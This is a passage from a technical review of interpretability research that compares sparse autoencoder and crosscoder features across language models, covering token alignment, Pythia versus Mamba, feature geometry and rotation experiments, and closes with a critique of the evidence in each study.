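ConSDL comes closest to answering the objection that a frozen dictionary would have perfect agreement between runs without recovering anything. Its runs differed in both starting weights and data order. In 16 synthetic settings with 3,072 to 12,288 known features, it recovered nearly all of them. With 12,288 equally common features, TopK SAEs had a mean cosine of only 0.18 with the true directions, which is hardly better than chance. Across all methods in these experiments, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (r = 0.90), so agreement is a reasonable guide to recovery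 when runs start from different random weights.

Aligned training also partly answers the objection, because it improves both agreement and reconstruction from random starts. Negative activations improve agreement but modestly worsen reconstruction. Archetypal SAEs did well on known features, but their agreement did not hold when tested with random starts. Ordered SAEs recovered known features on synthetic data but did not make whole dictionaries more repeatable on Gemma.

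Causal evidence is the weakest part of the case for all of these methods. The steering experiment with weight regularization sampled latents from each SAE separately, so it doesn't show whether matched latents have the same effect. ConSDL's evaluation covers directions, activations, reconstruction and the detection of labelled concepts, but not ablations. Li's test would fill this gap, and ConSDL dictionaries already exist for DINOv2, one of the two encoders Li used.

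## Features that respond to the same text in different language models

Researchers usually compare features across language models by training a separate dictionary on each model, running the same text through all the models, and pairing each latent with the most correlated latent in another model.

### Lining up the tokens

Activation correlation requires tokens that line up, but one model may have a single token for "1989" while another has "198" and "9". Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, solve this with an algorithm that Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote for two models and that they extend to any number:

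1. Compare the next token in every model, ignoring differences in case and spacing. If the text is the same, keep this position.
2. If it differs, add a token to the model that has covered the least text, and repeat until all the models have covered the same text.
3. Keep each model's activation at the last token of this window, where all the models have read exactly the same text.

The algorithm was run on English educational web pages with four models of one to two billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Of four million windows, 93% needed only one token from each model. The algorithm failed on nine of about 11,500 stretches of text, because of 17-digit numbers and scripts such as Khmer. Different tokenizers are therefore a small obstacle on English text. However, the comparison misses some latents. For example, a latent that fires only on "198" would seem inactive, because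 the algorithm keeps only the activation at "9".

The tokenizer also affects which features a model has. Bricken and colleagues used a tokenizer that splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, and found one latent that fires on the first token of these letters and another that fires on the second. In a model with one token per letter, the first latent would have no tokens to fire on.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, compares latents by how strongly they promote each token in the vocabulary, which avoids the need to align tokens. It calculates this by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's activations into token scores. This method requires a shared vocabulary and doesn't measure when a latent fires.

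### Two transformers that differ only in their seeds

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different random seeds, and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. For each latent, they found the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way.

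Bricken and colleagues studied four features in detail. The latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew had correlations of 0.91, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92 with their matches in the other model. Each was much less similar to any neuron in its own model. The most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.18 with the base64 latent and 0.1 with the Hebrew one. Bricken and colleagues chose features that are easy to define, so these four are not typical. As with the two latents for a journal abbreviation, the matched latents are also more similar in when they activate than in how they affect the model's output. The two Arabic latents both promote Arabic characters, but their effects on the whole vocabulary have a correlation of only 0.23.

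Individual neurons recur across models much less often than features do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. That figure depends on a strict rule. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a neuron's correlation with one in the other model must be more than 0.5 higher than it would be with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer.

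Bricken and colleagues call agreement between two seeds the weakest form of universality one could hope for. As evidence of a stronger form, they note that earlier studies of other networks also reported units for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. They based this comparison on resemblance and did not measure correlations.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also varied the architecture, comparing Pythia 160M, a transformer, with Mamba 130M. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, the Pile.

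Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on one million tokens and gave each Pythia latent i the score

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

where z and z′ are activations and j runs over the latents of *all* the Mamba layers, about 590,000 in total. Having so many candidates raises the score, while differences between the dictionaries lower it. To estimate both effects, they repeated the search with other SAEs.

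| Pythia's latents matched with | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A random SAE of equal size and sparsity | below 0.2 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs for a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| New SAEs for the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Over 55% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and over 25% had one above 0.95. Neurons again matched much less closely, with a mean correlation of 0.291.

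The change of architecture made little difference for most latents. Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. More than 60% of the differences were smaller than 0.05, and 90% lay between −0.23 and 0.07. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates. Matched latents also tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's fourth layer would usually match one around Mamba's eighth.

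RWKV, a third architecture that is a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, matched less well. The mean score was 0.61 for Pythia's latents matched to RWKV's and 0.49 in the other direction.

### Simple features match best

Latents with scores near 1 usually fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the complexity of features from 1 (a single token) to 4 (a high-level structure in varied contexts), and simpler features had higher scores. For example, the pairs for the phrase "more or less" and for "in" before a place had correlations of at least 0.68, while two pairs for vaguer concepts (kinds of intellectual works and the state of being something) had correlations below 0.36. Latents with scores under 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

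Two latents can be active on exactly the same tokens and still be only moderately correlated. Suppose that two latents for legal language are both active on two tokens in a contract and two in a court ruling. One has an activation of 3 on each contract token and 1 on each ruling token, and the other has the reverse. If both are inactive on the rest of a long text, their correlation is about 12/20 = 0.6. Such differences in activation strength are more likely between latents for broad themes than between latents for single tokens.

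A low score could mean that the other model lacks the feature or that its latent responds most strongly to different examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They warn that crosscoders could likewise misidentify a shared concept as a difference between models.

Complexity also explains why the score depends on the direction of the search. Mamba's latents had a mean score of 0.74 when matched to Pythia's, while Pythia's had a mean of 0.68 when matched to Mamba's. Scores fall in Pythia's deeper layers, and according to Wang and colleagues, a larger share of Mamba's layers contain mostly simple features. The higher score therefore reflects the mix of features in Mamba's dictionaries, not a closer resemblance between the models.

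### Similar circuits

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures perform one simple task. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a language model can predict "Potter" by repeating what followed "Harry" the first time. In transformers, one attention head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, a second head finds that position and raises the probability of "Potter". These two heads form an *induction circuit*.

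Wang and colleagues looked for Mamba's counterpart by running the model on texts of this form and on corrupted copies with one of the two words changed. They replaced the activations along a single path with those from the corrupted copy and checked how much the correct prediction weakened. Replacing the state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. A convolution in this layer mixes each token with the few before it, which combines "Harry" and "Potter". The combined information enters the state one token *after* "Potter", and the model retrieves it when "Harry" appears again.

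Both architectures store a word together with the one before it and look it up later, but Mamba stores it one position late. Wang and colleagues do not know why. They acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative. It also examines the models' own components instead of matched latents, so it does not test whether latents that fire on the same text have the same effects.

### Larger models and other families

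Ognev and colleagues compared four models from different developers, each with a different tokenizer. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a separate TopK SAE on each model, with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time. They used activations from one layer per model, about 85% of the way through the network, and matched latents across models by correlation over 100,000 aligned positions.

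The median best correlation was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models, which is well below Wang and colleagues' scores. Still, in a typical match, about 15 of the 50 positions where one latent was most active were also among the other's top 50, and chance would give none. Matching the individual dimensions of the residual streams, without a dictionary, gave a median of only 0.14.

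Evidence on model size is more limited. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a student project, compared SAEs for the first layer of models of three sizes and found higher correlations between models closer in size. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B and concluded that their representations are often similar, though much of its evidence concerns groups of features. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on models with 2.8 billion parameters and found higher scores than in the small models, with a mean of 0.79 between Pythia and Mamba.

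### What the dictionaries contribute to disagreement

Even two dictionaries for the same model differ, so the similarity score between them is a more realistic upper limit than 1 for comparisons between models.

The match rate between two models' dictionaries can understate how many features the models share, because even two dictionaries for the same model don't match completely. Suppose that 40% of the latents for model A have a match in a dictionary for model B. If only 50% have a match in a second dictionary for A, even a perfect copy of A would score only 50%. Relative to this ceiling, the overlap is 40/50 = 80%. If the same-model score were 90%, the overlap would be 40/90 ≈ 44%, and most of the disagreement would come from differences between the models.

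The ratio says more about some features than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that a new dictionary for A contains a match for latent i, and let uᵢ be 1 if B has the same feature and 0 if it does not. If dictionaries for B find the shared features equally reliably, then on average

cross-model score / same-model score = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

Features that return reliably therefore affect the scores most. In the extreme case, half of A's latents return every time and the other half never do. The 80% then describes only the reliable half, and the scores would be the same whether B had all of the remaining features or none of them.

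Wang and colleagues measured the ceiling in several settings. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the Mamba score and a perfect 1 also appears when comparing two sets of SAEs for the same Pythia model.

| Setting | Same Pythia | Other Pythia | Mamba | Share of gap already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 61% |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 69% |
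| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 77% |
| Code instead of general text | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 76% |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 59% |

Most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba thus appears even when the model stays the same. In the main experiment, switching to another Pythia model accounts for a further 25% of the gap, and switching to Mamba accounts for the last 14%. These shares are rough, because the effects that lower the correlation may not be additive.

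Differences between SAE training runs explain less of the disagreement between Ognev and colleagues' models than of that between Pythia and Mamba. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds had a median best correlation of 0.77, against 0.45 between models. Dividing the between-model correlation by the same-model one, a correction sometimes used for noisy measurements, gives 0.45/0.77 ≈ 0.58 here and 0.681/0.806 ≈ 0.84 for Pythia and Mamba. The correction assumes that each latent is a fixed signal plus independent noise, and the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs. Still, the two same-model scores are similar, so noisy dictionaries alone can't explain why the four families agree so much less than Pythia and Mamba do.

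One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match, while Ognev and colleagues compared only one layer per model. A feature that appears earlier in Llama than in Gemma could be absent from that comparison. Another is that Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training text. Separate dictionaries may also miss some common structure. A single dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on all four models reached 0.79, although its training also encourages agreement.

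### What the text contributes to agreement

Comparing two models on the same text can make them look more alike than they are. A latent that fires on every semicolon will have a near-perfect match in any model that represents the current token, even if the models process that token very differently afterwards. Such latents can raise the average score considerably. If the quarter of Pythia's latents with scores above 0.95 average 0.97, the other three quarters average only about 0.58.

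An SAE can find features of this kind even in an untrained network. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file". Heap and colleagues later found the same in larger random networks. SAEs trained on two untrained networks with the same tokenizer could therefore have many matching latents. Wang and colleagues' random baseline does not rule this out, because it replaces the trained SAE with a random one but keeps the trained network.

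A shared tokenizer can create more subtle matches. One of Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents fires on single digits and predicts that the next token is *not* a digit, mostly because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Other models can learn the same rule if they use this tokenizer, but not if they give each digit its own token.

The features two models share also depend on their training corpora. In Bricken and colleagues' models, the latent for the journal abbreviation fires on 0.02% of tokens because the Pile contains so many scientific citations. Those citations could lead a second model trained on the Pile to learn the same feature, but a model trained on novels would not see them. Agreement can also come from the text used to train the dictionaries. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on vectors representing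 astrophysics papers and machine learning papers, and only a small subset of features appeared in both. For ten pairs of these shared features, the activations had an average similarity of 0.91, so features that belong to both fields can match closely.

The text used for the comparison also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues' mean score for Pythia and Mamba was 0.681 on a general corpus and 0.745 on code. This 0.064 difference is larger than the 0.044 difference between the scores for the second Pythia and Mamba in the main experiment, so comparing scores from studies that used different texts could easily be misleading.

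Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose a design that removes most of these shortcuts. They plan to compare models that each learned a single language and share no vocabulary. The models would read translations of the same sentences, and the Hungarian algorithm would pair latents by how strongly they respond to each sentence, which avoids aligning tokens. Shuffling the sentences for one model would show how much agreement arises by chance. The proposal has no results yet, and translations still share topics, numbers and some punctuation. One of its baselines matches a model's latents with a reordered copy of themselves, which must give a perfect score. A second SAE for the same model would give a realistic upper limit on agreement, but the proposal doesn't include one.

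## Whether the dictionaries of different models have the same geometry

The features of two models may be arranged in the same way even if the individual features differ. Lan and colleagues call this hypothesis *analogous feature universality*. They compare it to a right triangle whose corners are labeled A, B and C in one model and X, Y and Z in another. Once the corners are matched, you can check whether the triangles have the same shape, regardless of how each is rotated.

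Most earlier comparisons of networks tested whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) does this by counting how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another. The overlap was typically higher for the activations of TopK SAEs than for the models' original vectors, especially when the models handled different kinds of data. Lan and colleagues compare features instead of inputs, so they have to pair the latents first.

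### Scores for pairs of language models

Lan and colleagues pair latents by their activations, then discard unreliable pairs, including those with a correlation below 0.1 and those that fire on punctuation. Two latents that fire on exclamation marks may track different things, such as names in "I am BOB!" and food in "that cat ate!" The researchers then compute SVCCA, which looks for matching axes, and RSA, which compares the distances between features, for both the real pairs and shuffled ones.

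For Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, almost every pair of layers scored higher than shuffled pairs, with p-values of 0.01 or less. Pairs that included layer 0 never did. Scores were highest between the middle layers, roughly layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model and 4 to 7 of the larger one. Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004.

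The layer 25 SAEs for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA score of only 0.3, although the activations of their paired latents had a mean correlation of 0.66. The difference in SAE type may have lowered the score, as may the fact that one SAE had twice as many latents.

Lan and colleagues also compared models with their own instruction-tuned versions. At layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, the SVCCA score was 0.84 and the RSA score 0.25, and about half of the pairs survived the filters. For Gemma 2 9B, RSA was low except between matching layers. An instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two should be similar. The RSA of only 0.25 in the Gemma 1 2B comparison therefore makes the 0.195 between two separate Gemma models look less weak.

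Lan and colleagues next looked at groups of features about one topic. They asked GPT-4 for lists of keywords, edited the lists by hand, and collected the latents whose top tokens included one of the words. The table shows the results for layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and for layers 12 and 14 of Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, with SVCCA scores for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Topic | Pythia: pairs | Pythia: SVCCA | Pythia: RSA | Gemma: pairs | Gemma: SVCCA |
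|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

Every group except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07) scored significantly higher than its shuffled pairs, and every group scored higher than random groups of features of the same size. A group of 32 features for month names had an RSA score of 0.76 in Pythia. This is the clearest sign of shared geometry in the study, and it fits the earlier finding that the months form a circle in several models.

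The topic labels are loose. In the emotions group, "free" was one of the two most common keywords in both models, though it seldom names an emotion. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing each topic with an equally large set of well-correlated pairs from any topic, but they did not run this control. Without it, one can't tell whether features about emotions are unusually well aligned or whether any well-correlated pairs would align as well.

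### How far these scores go

The scores describe a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues report that 10–30% of pairs survive the filters, but their counts for individual layers of Pythia go as low as 6%, and for Llama only 7% survived. The filters use activations and tokens, not decoder directions, so they don't automatically produce a high score, but they keep only pairs whose features already tend to fire on the same inputs.

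Some of the discarded pairs were probably noise. In a comparison of two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, dropping the latents that fire on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping the latents for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

Beating a random shuffle is also easy. Suppose each model's features form two well-separated clumps of equal size, one for words and one for numbers, and the arrangement within each clump is unrelated between the models. Nearly half of all distances are then short in both models and the rest are long in both, which is enough for an RSA score of about 0.75. Shuffling the pairs would reduce the score to 0. With thousands of pairs, even a slight resemblance of this kind gives a tiny p-value. Shuffling only within clumps or topics would be a harder test.

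The shuffled scores suggest why the SVCCA scores are much higher than the RSA scores. If two lists of *n* numbers are unrelated, the absolute value of their correlation averages about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.12 for 46 and 0.16 for 24. Lan and colleagues' shuffled SVCCA scores for groups of these sizes are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.15. Averaging over two axes would have given about 0.08, 0.17 and 0.23. So the SVCCA scores seem to use only one main axis from each dictionary, out of hundreds or thousands. A score of 0.70 would then mean that the two models order their features similarly along that one axis, which might only separate common features from rare ones. RSA uses all the dimensions.

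A comparison along one axis would also be sensitive to which feature pairs are included. For layers 2 and 3 of the two Pythia models, removing pairs that shared a feature with another pair raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

The quality of the SAEs matters at least as much as the choice of models. Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Pythia 70M on 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the public ones were trained on. With these, only 2–4% of pairs passed the filters. Two such SAEs that differed only in their seeds had a mean SVCCA score of 0.376 at the same layer, far below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues' SAEs showed some similarity to the public ones for the same network at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none at layers 2 and 4. Two SAEs for the children's-story model, by contrast, reached 0.94. Changing the dictionary size or the text used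 for the pairing had no clear effect.

In the control with random weights, SAEs trained on a randomized Pythia 70M had very low scores against SAEs for the real model, and only 1% of pairs survived. But both sets of SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, so the 1% should be compared with the 2–4% for trained networks under the same conditions, not with the 20–30% for the public SAEs. The difference is still in the expected direction, but it is smaller, which makes the control weaker evidence.

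Lan and colleagues conclude that language models learn "weakly universal" features, and that SAEs can capture some of these features and the relations among them, but not consistently. Despite the name of their hypothesis, they do not claim that models converge on one set of features. They note that many parts of the feature spaces don't match, which might be due to the SAEs rather than the models.

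### Rotating one model into another

If two models had the same geometry, a single rotation should map one model's activations onto the other's, and an SAE trained on the first model should then work on the second. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds and on a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match.

McCann trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on each model. The SAE for the first Pythia seed reconstructed another seed's activations poorly. The average explained variance ranged from 0.75 near the input to −2.11, and it was negative from the third of the six layers onward, which means the reconstruction there was worse than always predicting the mean.

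The repair is an orthogonal Procrustes fit. Let A contain the second model's activations and B the first model's, with one row per token and the mean subtracted. The fit looks for the rotation R (reflections are allowed too) that brings AR as close as possible to B:

‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

Only the last term depends on R, so the trace has to be as large as possible. A singular value decomposition splits AᵀB into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has nonnegative numbers s₁, s₂ and so on along its diagonal. With Q = VᵀRᵀU, the trace equals s₁Q₁₁ + s₂Q₂₂ + … . Q is orthogonal too, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Q is the identity. That gives

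R = UVᵀ

After this rotation, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other Pythia seeds. In the bracket models it explained 97.6–99.0%, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on the model it was trained on. Five more bracket models that shared no weights gave nearly the same result. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

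Two results support "randomly". The distance between R and the identity matrix I averaged 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The eigenvalues of R were also spread around the unit circle as those of random rotations are (p = 1.000). In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

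The conclusion that R is a random rotation is probably right, but it is little evidence about features. The squared distance equals 2d − 2 tr(R), so any rotation with a trace near zero passes the first test. A matrix that shifts each coordinate by one place has a trace of zero and perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues, so it would pass both tests, though it isn't random. McCann ruled out such reorderings separately. The high p-value is also unremarkable, because the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spread more evenly than the test assumes. Most importantly, fitting R to two sets of unrelated random vectors would also produce a random rotation. The result confirms that the models' axes are arbitrary, as expected from random starting weights, but it would hold whether or not the models had learned the same features.

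McCann also fitted a rotation between two checkpoints of one Pythia seed, taken after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps. An SAE at layer 3 had an explained variance of 0.91 at the checkpoint it was trained on. At the other checkpoint, its explained variance was −0.86 before the rotation and 0.73 after it. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which McCann describes as about half of the orthogonal group. This description is misleading, because nearly all rotations in 512 dimensions are at a distance of about 32. At a distance of 16.81, the cosine between an axis and its rotated copy is 0.72 on average, compared with about 0 for a random rotation. The two checkpoints therefore share much of their coordinate system. In the bracket model, an SAE transferred between checkpoints at 30,000 and 58,000 steps with an explained variance of 0.90–0.95 without any rotation. McCann calls the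 Pythia result the most dubious part of the work, because it comes from one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints.

### Directions that match too well

McCann reports that, before any rotation, at least 99% of the latents at Pythia's intermediate layers had a match in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the mean best cosine was 0.91–0.93. To explain this, McCann proposes that the decoders agree across seeds while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

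This explanation can't be complete. If the second model's activations are rotated copies of the first model's, a dictionary that reconstructs them needs rotated decoder directions as well. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a direction and its rotated copy are almost perpendicular. An SAE eight times as wide as the residual stream has 4,096 latents, and the best match among that many random directions has a cosine of about 0.18. A mean of 0.91 is therefore incompatible with two dictionaries that have each learned their own model's features in its own random coordinates. It is also higher than one would expect even for a single network, since Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same model shared only 30–42% of their features. McCann's ReLU SAEs and lower threshold account for some of that difference, but they wouldn't align dictionaries whose axes differed by a random rotation.

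The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. This is a conjecture, because McCann does not report the SAEs' seeds, but the small training set makes it plausible. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 65,536 activation vectors (256 sequences of 256 tokens), whereas Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens.

SAEs can also perform well when their decoder directions stay close to their random starting points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE whose loss levelled off early, while its directions were still near where they started. It also reports that SAEs trained with every direction held to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point were competitive with ordinary ones on several evaluations. If two SAEs start from the same directions, and each direction drifts independently to a cosine of 0.96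 with its starting point, corresponding directions in the two SAEs will have a cosine of about 0.96² ≈ 0.92, which is the level McCann found.

McCann says that Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues, among others, used decoder cosines across models. But both groups paired latents from different models by their activations, so the puzzle does not undermine their results.

### Good reconstruction without shared features

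The restored explained variance may not reflect shared features, because an SAE can also reconstruct vectors that contain none of the model's features. As a baseline, McCann fed the bracket model's SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94–98% of their variance. McCann uses this baseline to show how badly the SAE does on another seed's activations, which it reconstructs less well than the random vectors.

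A Procrustes rotation lines up those axes. Recovery after rotation is 97.6–99.0%, only slightly better than the 94–98% for Gaussian noise, so most of it could come from matching the covariance. McCann did not run the Gaussian baseline on Pythia, where recovery was less complete.

Explained variance also gives most weight to a few strong axes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted Procrustes rotations between models each trained on a single language. At layer 8, the norm of the remaining error was 79–93% of the norm of the target activations, and 68–74% of the error lay outside the 50 strongest directions. The rotation was still good enough for retrieval across languages, and more flexible maps did no better. A rotation can therefore align what matters for one task while leaving most of the smaller directions unmatched, and many sparse features may lie among those.

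McCann's most direct evidence about individual features comes from running the first seed's SAE on both models and correlating each latent's activations over the same tokens. Without rotation, the average correlation on Pythia was at most 0.08. With rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15–51% of latents exceeded 0.5. The rotation preserves some of what the latents respond to, since matching the covariance alone would not make them fire on the same tokens. But the correlations are well below 1, the value they would all have if the models were exact rotated copies, and McCann acknowledges a remaining difference that a rotation doesn't capture.

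There is no comparable evidence about causal effects. McCann took steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia model and added them, without rotating them, to Pythia models trained from other seeds. The vectors disturbed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did the original model's. McCann recommends rotating such vectors first, but lists the expected improvement as a prediction, not a result.

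### Carrying single latents across

Transferring latents between models and scoring them one by one is more informative than a single figure for the whole dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for smaller and larger models of the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained two maps between the residual streams, one in each direction, with a penalty when one fails to undo the other. The maps are affine, so they can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it. To use a small model's SAE on a large one, they map the large model's activation into the small model's space, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back.

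The SAEs transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B left 21–42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one 3,584, so a transferred SAE's reconstructions can't span the larger model's whole space. A transferred SAE is still a good starting point for training. On Pythia, training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the maps.

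Chen and colleagues measured how well each latent transferred by multiplying its activation by how strongly it promotes the actual next token, then correlating this product between the original latent and its transferred version. They split GPT-2's latents into structural ones, which kept firing when a language model replaced a sentence's content but kept its form, and semantic ones, which did not. For example, a latent for the last comma in a list is structural and a latent for food is semantic. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language showed a similar split, working well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may keep the smaller one's structural features and use its extra dimensions for more specific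 topics.

### A test that would decide

A better version of McCann's experiment would train each model's SAE from a different random seed, on far more text, and report how far the decoder directions move from their starting points. Chen and colleagues already measured this movement for Pythia. If the near-perfect cosines between unrotated decoders fell to about 0.18 with different seeds, the shared initialization would explain the original values.

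The next step is to fit the rotation R on one set of texts, apply it to the first model's decoder directions, and match the rotated directions with the second model's. This tests McCann's account and Lan and colleagues' hypothesis together, because a single rotation would have to align thousands of directions. The matching score should lie between the chance level and the agreement of two SAEs trained on the same model. A score near the upper end of that range would be strong evidence of shared geometry.

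The rotation test also needs a control that matches the covariance but scrambles everything else. One can build this control by ranking each model's main axes of variation by strength, matching axes of the same rank, and choosing the sign of each at random. If this arbitrary rotation restored explained variance as well as the Procrustes fit does, explained variance would not be evidence of shared features. McCann proposes to abandon the rotation account if rotating fails to improve reconstruction for some pair of very large models. That standard is too lenient, because the scrambled rotation would probably improve reconstruction too.

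Finally, the matched latents should fire on the same held-out tokens and have similar effects when ablated. SAEs trained on the same model again serve as the reference for both comparisons.

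## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Matching separately trained dictionaries can miss features that two models share, for example when one dictionary splits a feature across several latents and the other represents it with one. Joint training removes the matching step by training one dictionary on all the models at once, so latent 17 is the same latent in each of them.

### How a crosscoder works

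Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the most common design. Suppose models A and B read the same text and have activations x_A and x_B at the same token. The crosscoder computes one sparse code *z* from both and then reconstructs each model's activation from that code:

z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + e)

x̂_A = D_A z + b_A

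x̂_B = D_B z + b_B

Each latent therefore has two encoder rows and two decoder directions, but only one activation per token. The two directions can have different lengths and even different numbers of dimensions, so the models need no common axes. The loss is

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are latent i's decoder directions in the two models.

The plus sign inside the last bracket means that the penalty adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models. A latent with a direction of length 1 in each model therefore adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as two separate latents with one direction each. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, the single latent would add only √2 ≈ 1.41, and merging would always reduce the penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025)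 report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version produces no latents that belong to one model only.

To sort latents into shared and exclusive ones, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. The *relative decoder norm* for model B is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

It is 0.5 if the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions, near 1 if it contributes only to B's and near 0 if it contributes only to A's. Some studies use a variant, Δ, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Here are three invented latents for a base model (A) and a chat model made from it (B):

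| Latent | Length in A | Length in B | R | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency adverbs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Polite phrases | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Refusing a request | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The refusal latent is exclusive to the chat model under the rule Δ ≥ 0.9 but not under the rule R > 0.95, and both rules are in use. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed limits by fitting the boundaries to the distribution of norms. With more than two models, each has its own share of a latent. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a model as dominating a latent if its share exceeds one half. The models can also be checkpoints of one training run, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

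### Claude before and after fine-tuning

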